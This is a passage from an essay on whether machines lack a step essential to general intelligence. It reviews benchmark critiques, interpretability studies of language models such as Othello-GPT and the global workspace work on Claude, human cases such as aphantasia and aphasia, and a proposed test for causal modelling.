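Small errors could account for much of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will complete an 8-disk tower 77% of the time, a 10-disk tower 36% of the time and a 15-disk tower practically never. Its accuracy on each move is the same throughout, even though the drop in completed towers looks like a sudden loss of understanding. The study also had no human comparison, and few people could write out a thousand moves without a mistake. Later in 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had copies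 of a language model vote on each move of a 20-disk tower, and the system made more than a million moves without an error. They had told the model which strategy to follow, so the result shows that the system could carry out a strategy reliably, but not whether it could find one.

The Apple study therefore found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, but it did not establish a limit on what machines can do. It is also weak evidence about unfamiliar tasks, because the Tower of Hanoi is one of the best-known puzzles in computer science.

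### Gaps that critics still cite

**Learning from few examples.** Astra needed less practice at new games than people did, which would have been surprising in early 2026. Critics can answer that its training should count as experience too. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by age 13, while Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. Defenders reply that children start with a brain that evolution shaped over millions of years. Chollet's definition accounts for both training and built-in knowledge, but nobody knows how to measure evolution's contribution in the same units as training text.

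**Lasting learning after training.** The ARC-AGI-3 results show that software can give a model enough memory for a single game. They don't show that a model with fixed weights can get steadily better at a job over several months, as a new employee does. Researchers could test this by giving people and machines a long series of related games over several weeks and comparing how much each improved from the first game to the last.

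**Reliability on long tasks.** When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026 with its perfect ARC-AGI-3 score, users complained that it paused during long tasks to ask strange questions and sometimes repeated the same steps in a loop. TecStudio, which relays these reports from the website Wccftech, adds that the model scored no higher than its predecessor on an index of coding tasks. User complaints are weak evidence of how often these problems occur, but they do suggest that learning an unfamiliar game and finishing a long piece of ordinary work are separate abilities.

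Whether a gap in physical skill matters for general intelligence depends on the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skill out of their ten abilities, while ARC Prize's version of Chollet's definition covers any skill a person can acquire. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That still means 40 failures in every thousand attempts at one job in a well-organised factory, and cooking in a stranger's kitchen would be much harder.

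Neither of the two best-known critics of language models thinks such gaps are permanent. LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, which builds systems around learned world models. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy quoted him saying language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He expects the gap to be clearest in the physical world, where a system can't rely on text.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for many years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. Expansión reported in September 2026 that he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was generally intelligent. Some of Astra's behaviour fits his view. In one experiment, ARC Prize let it run code, and it wrote its own maze solvers, planners and programs for keeping track of a game. But it scored 99.9% without running code, using notes in a shorthand of objects, positions and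 rules that it made up during play. Marcus could count the shorthand as symbols, but if so, a neural network came up with them without anyone building a separate symbolic system into it.

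## Looking for the step inside machines and people

Astra's scores on unfamiliar games show what the model can do, but not how it does it. It might carry out the step that critics think machines lack, or it might get the same results some other way. To find out which, researchers have to look inside the network. They can ask a similar question about people, because some people lack an ability that seems essential to thought and still think well.

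### One test for both claims

The test starts with a functional description of the step. Researchers then check as many systems as possible to see whether each one carries out the step and whether it has the ability that supposedly depends on it.

| | The system has the ability | The system lacks the ability |
|---|---|---|
| It carries out the step | If it is a digital computer, the direct claim fails for this step | The same, and the step is not enough for the ability |
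| It does not carry out the step | The implied claim fails for this step | Both claims survive |

Each claim is that something never happens, so one clear counterexample refutes it, while support builds up more slowly. The implied claim becomes more likely if the step and the ability always appear and disappear together, but a network may gain both just by being larger. A better test is to remove the step from a working system, see whether the ability disappears too, and then put the step back. Researchers can do this to a network as often as they like, but in people they mostly depend on strokes and natural differences.

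### A game board inside a network

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. A legal move traps some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who owns each square. The model still produced legal moves almost every time, even when tested on the quarter of possible games that the researchers had kept out of its training.

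To see whether it kept track of the board, they trained probes, which are small separate programs that read one fact from a network's internal numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

**w** · **x** + *b*,

where **x** is the list of internal numbers, and **w** and *b* are what the probe learns. A positive result means that the fact holds. Linear probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones. More complicated probes had error rates as low as 1.7%, but a complicated probe might be working out the board itself. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes were almost perfect if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The board had been there all along, in a form that nobody had thought to look for.

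A probe can also find information that a network never uses, so both teams changed the internal board. When they flipped or erased a disc there, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses these results in a theory with three tiers of understanding. A system has conceptual understanding if it connects different descriptions of the same thing, such as "the orange bridge in San Francisco" and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it represents how things are and, in the more advanced form, updates that representation as they change. It has principled understanding if it has found a rule that unifies many facts.

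Othello-GPT belongs in the middle tier. The direct claim fails if the missing step is keeping track of a changing situation without seeing it. But Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, and near the end of a game the model seemed to rely less on its internal board and more on shortcuts.

The clearest example of the top tier is a tiny network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means subtracting 113 whenever the total is 113 or more. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which becomes 13. At first the network memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes, it began to get nearly all the new ones right.

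The researchers found that it had started to treat numbers as angles. On a circle divided into 113 parts, 55 is about 175.2° and 71 is about 226.2°. Together they make 401.4°, which is a full turn plus 41.4°, the angle for 13. The network combined the angles with rules that students learn in trigonometry, such as

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*.

It did this on several circles at once, turning at different speeds, so that only the right answer scored well on all of them. Nobody had given it the method. A digital computer can therefore also find a general rule behind a set of examples, at least in a small and tidy case.

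### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced similar processes in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model. They built a more readable copy of parts of the network, mapped which internal features affected which others, and checked the map by changing those features in the original.

In one test, the model had to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" were active before the model began the second line, and the line it wrote ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". Although it produces one token at a time, the model had selected the last word in advance and written towards it. This is direct evidence against the view that machines lack understanding because they cannot plan ahead.

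The model's method for adding 36 and 59 was less familiar. One pathway estimated the total at around 92, while others worked out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. A model's explanation of its own thinking is therefore poor evidence of the steps it took. People also misreport their reasons. Psychologists have shown this by secretly switching the photograph a person has just chosen and asking them to explain the choice.

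### Accurate predictions without the underlying law

A network can predict well without having learned what produces the data. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible. But a model with a proper map should give the same options after any two routes that end at the same junction, and different options after routes that end at different junctions. The models often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by one model's directions, it included streets that couldn't exist. A model trained on the shortest routes completed nearly all journeys correctly, but only about two-thirds when the researchers forced a detour at about one turn in a hundred.

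In a 2025 study, Vafa and colleagues trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, which Newton's law of gravity gives directly. Its predictions didn't follow Newton's law and implied a different, meaningless formula for each group of solar systems.

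The orbit network had an ability without the step. It could predict orbits without the law of gravity, and so could Kepler, who died before Newton was born. But the network failed when the question changed from positions to forces, so answering new kinds of question may still require the law. These studies show that researchers have to test for a law separately, however good the predictions are. They don't show that networks can't learn underlying laws, since the network that did modular addition found a rule that worked for every case.

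### A shared workspace

The experiments so far concern particular tasks. Global workspace theory, which the psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s, offers a better candidate for a step behind intelligence in general. According to the theory, specialised processes do most of the brain's work, separately and without awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared "workspace", where many of these processes can use it. A person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

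Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models. They began with concepts that a model is ready to put into words, even if it doesn't. To find these, they measured how small changes inside the network affect what it might write, now or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated

J<sub>ℓ</sub> = E[∂**h**<sub>final,*t*′</sub> / ∂**h**<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub>],

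where **h**<sub>ℓ,*t*</sub> is the vector for token *t* at that layer, and **h**<sub>final,*t*′</sub> is the vector at the last layer for the same token or a later one. E is an average over a thousand texts, which removes effects peculiar to any one of them. The result links each word in the vocabulary to a direction inside the network.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the direction for "spider" was active in its middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" directions and changed nothing else, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this one, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

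Another experiment separated flexible uses of a piece of information from routine ones. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French".

| Task | Before the swap | After the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
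| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether another language appears in it (a French sentence did) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently had the information in more than one place, and only some tasks used the copy in the workspace. The researchers also suppressed the ten most active workspace directions at each token. When they did this across enough layers, two-step reasoning almost disappeared, but the model still judged the mood of a text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

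If the missing step is selecting a little information and making it available for many purposes, these results refute the direct claim. They also give the implied claim some support, because flexible reasoning disappeared when the researchers suppressed the step. But under suppression, the model solved mathematics problems much more reliably if it wrote out its working. It could apparently write down what it would otherwise have held in the workspace, as people do with pencil and paper. The ability therefore depended less on where the model kept the intermediate results than on whether it kept them.

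Anthropic was studying its own products, so outside checks matter. Nanda, who leads research on the inner workings of language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced the central results on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, he calls the evidence for a kind of working memory overwhelming. But he is less sure of some details and takes no position on the comparison with the brain. The method also misses concepts that have no single-token name. In a broader test, one swap had to work for several questions, and it did so in only 76 of 192 trials.

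### How far these mechanisms differ from human ones

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the brain version of workspace theory, compare the two in detail. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, welcome the similarities but list several differences:

- In a brain, information enters the workspace in a sudden, all-or-nothing burst. Claude's middle layers also settle sharply on one reading of an ambiguous word, but it is unclear whether they have the same kind of competition.
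- People can hold about three or four items in mind. Claude's workspace can hold around 25 active words, though these seem to amount to only about six separate ideas.
- Brain activity circulates in loops, while a language model's signals pass through its layers in one direction. The model gets a loop only by reading what it has written.
- Claude has no body, and its connections don't change as a result of a conversation, so it keeps no lasting memory of events.

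A critic could add any of these features to the description of the step. Claude might then fail to qualify, but the critic would also have to show that the added feature matters for creativity or general intelligence. Lasting memory plausibly matters, but it is less obvious that sudden bursts of activity do, because an information-sharing system might work well without them.

Beckmann and Queloz draw a different contrast with human thought. They describe a language model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, in which general rules, rough short cuts and memorised fragments all contribute to the same answer. A bad mechanism can influence the answer more than a good one. For example, models have a circuit that follows the logic of an argument, but they are less likely to accept a valid argument if its statements sound absurd. People make this mistake too, but according to Beckmann and Queloz, people,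 unlike models, can notice a short cut, override it and look for one simple explanation. They wrote before the workspace study, which suggests that a model's mechanisms share more information than their account implies, although this does not necessarily mean that the model can control which mechanism determines its answer.

If researchers have found a step inside a machine, it is wrong to claim that machines lack that step, even if people carry it out differently. A network that adds by rotating angles has a general rule for addition, even though no child learns to add that way. These differences do matter for reliability, because a model that has a good mechanism may not use it every time.

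### People who lack a supposed step

Many people say they think in pictures, but around one person in a hundred reports having no mental images at all, a condition called aphantasia. The difference can also be measured. Most people's pupils shrink slightly when they imagine a bright shape, but in 2022 Lachlan Kay and colleagues found no such response in people with aphantasia. In a later study by Kay and others, people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate than average at deciding whether two rotated objects were the same. Ed Catmull, who co-founded the animation studio Pixar, has aphantasia, so a career in visual art and technology doesn't require mental pictures.

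The inner voice isn't universal either. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared adults who reported a lot of inner speech with adults who reported very little. Those with little were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes, but about as good at switching between tasks.

Some people who lose language after a stroke can still reason or compose music. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men who could no longer use grammar to work out who did what to whom in a sentence. The men could still do arithmetic that depended on order and brackets, such as telling 59 − 13 from 13 − 59. An earlier patient of Varley's with similar damage could reason about causes and about other people's false beliefs. The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin lost much of his ability to speak and understand speech after strokes in the 1950s, but later wrote his fifth symphony.

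These cases are evidence against the implied claim that every adult needs mental pictures, inner speech or grammar while thinking. One limit is that Varley's patients had used language for decades before their strokes, so it may have been essential for learning to reason. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas found some support for this in Nicaragua. Deaf adults who had learned an early form of the new sign language, which had few words for mental states, did poorly on tests of false belief, but they improved as they learned more of these words.

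The second limit is that a missing experience doesn't prove that the processing is missing. In 2025 Shuai Chang and colleagues could tell what people with aphantasia were trying to imagine from activity in the visual areas of their brains. These people may carry out some of the processing behind a mental picture without seeing one.

Finally, people may depend much more heavily on other steps. James Waltz and colleagues reported in 1999 that patients with damage to the front of the brain could put people in order of height if each fact followed on from the last, but did very badly when the facts were jumbled and they had to combine them. This resembles what happened when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed Claude's workspace. Melissa Duff and colleagues found in 2013 that adults with severe memory loss scored much lower than others on standard tests of creative thinking. So people may well need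 to hold facts together and remember events to do their best thinking. But this is evidence about human brains, and a machine with a different design might not have the same needs.

### A worked example: causal models

Suppose a critic proposes that the missing step is building a causal model and using it to predict the effects of interventions. In functional terms, this means observing an unfamiliar system, representing which parts affect which others, and using that representation to predict what will happen when somebody forces one part into a new state. This description doesn't mention machines, so it doesn't make the direct claim true by definition.

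The test must separate causal knowledge from knowledge of patterns. Imagine two boxes, each with three lamps, A, B and C. In the first box, A drives both B and C. In the second, B drives A, and A drives C. In each box, the lamp that no other lamp drives is on half the time, and each of the other two matches the lamp that drives it 90% of the time.

Anyone who only watches the lamps will see the same patterns in both boxes. When B is on in either box, C is on in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. The boxes differ only when somebody forces a lamp on.

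| Box | C is on when B happens to be on | C is on when somebody forces B on |
|---|---|---|
| A drives B and C | 82% | 50% |
| B drives A, and A drives C | 82% | 82% |

The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes the first quantity as P(C | B) and the second as P(C | do(B)). In the test, participants watch the lamps and may force A on or off, but never B. Forcing A on makes B come on 90% of the time in the first box and leaves it at 50% in the second. Participants who know that the box has no hidden parts can work out from this which way the influence runs, and then predict what forcing B would do. They have never seen B forced, so they can't rely on a remembered pattern.

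A full test would use several hundred boxes with more lamps and newly randomised wiring. Adults and machines would get the same information and the same number of trials. Before collecting any results, the researchers and the critic would agree on three measures:

1. **Predicting interventions.** The score is 1 − *E*/*E*<sub>0</sub>, where *E* is the participant's average error on interventions they haven't seen, and *E*<sub>0</sub> is the average error of a program that knows only the patterns. A score of 0 means no causal knowledge, and 1 is perfect. A machine passes if it scores at least as well as the median adult.
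2. **Using an internal model.** A probe must read the wiring of new boxes from the machine's internal numbers. When researchers reverse one connection there, the machine's predictions must change to fit the new wiring in at least half the boxes. Random changes of the same size should do this in no more than 5%. A higher bar than half would be unfair, since even the swaps on Claude's two-step questions worked only 70% of the time.
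3. **The wider ability.** Participants learn unfamiliar games and carry out small research projects, which experts judge without knowing who did them. The standard is again the median adult, or for the projects the median trained researcher.

The direct claim predicts that no digital computer will pass the first two measures. The implied claim predicts that no system without the step will reach the standard on the third. It also predicts that if a system does reach that standard, suppressing its causal model will lower its score below the standard, but random disruptions of the same size won't.

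A machine that passed the first two measures would refute the direct claim for causal modelling, even if it were very bad at research. A machine that did excellent research but scored close to zero on the boxes would be strong evidence against the implied claim. If suppression ruined the research of every successful system, whatever its design, the implied claim would gain a lot of support.

Familiar questions could still mislead the researchers, since a model may remember the answers from its training. Keller and Eisenmann describe this criticism of GPT-4's high scores on published tests of false belief, and another study in which an assistant wrote forty new tests to avoid the problem. Random wiring serves the same purpose here. The instructions must also not explain how to work out the wiring, or the test would measure how well the machine follows a person's method.

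Probes can give both false positives and false negatives. Li and colleagues found a faint, jumbled board layout even when they trained probes on a random re-encoding of the moves instead of the model's internal numbers. Part of such a pattern may come from the method itself, so the second measure requires the machine to use what the probe finds. But the first linear probes on Othello-GPT missed a board that was there. If a machine predicts interventions well and the probe finds nothing, nobody knows yet how the machine does so. A low score on the boxes may also come from trouble reading the format, for example, so the researchers should present the boxes in text, in pictures and as real switches.

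A machine might also write a program to work out the wiring. That would still count against the direct claim, because a digital computer would be carrying out the step. The researchers would then have to look for the causal model in both the program and the network.

### Why a felt step escapes the test

The critic might instead say the missing step is the feeling of grasping why one lamp lights another. Two systems could process the same information in the same way, one with this feeling and one without. They would make the same predictions about the boxes, a probe would find the same wiring in both, and reversing a connection would have the same effect. The critic therefore could not name a score that only the system with the feeling would reach.

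Asking the machine doesn't help. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed part of Claude's workspace, its descriptions of its own experience became flat and mechanical, but so did its descriptions of other people's experiences, such as waiting for bad news. The experiment shows which processes Claude uses to write about feelings, but not whether it has any. In the external commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, Patrick Butlin and three co-authors consider the workspace results the most significant evidence of consciousness yet found in a language model, but they remain very uncertain whether such models feel anything.

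Dehaene and Naccache would reject the critic's description. They think that being conscious of something is having that information in the workspace, so the idea of a feeling with no function is confused. Someone who disagrees can say that the feeling has a function in thinking, such as directing attention to what matters. They can then describe that function and test for it, as with causal models. If the feeling has no function, a system without it loses no ability, so creativity and general intelligence can't depend on it.
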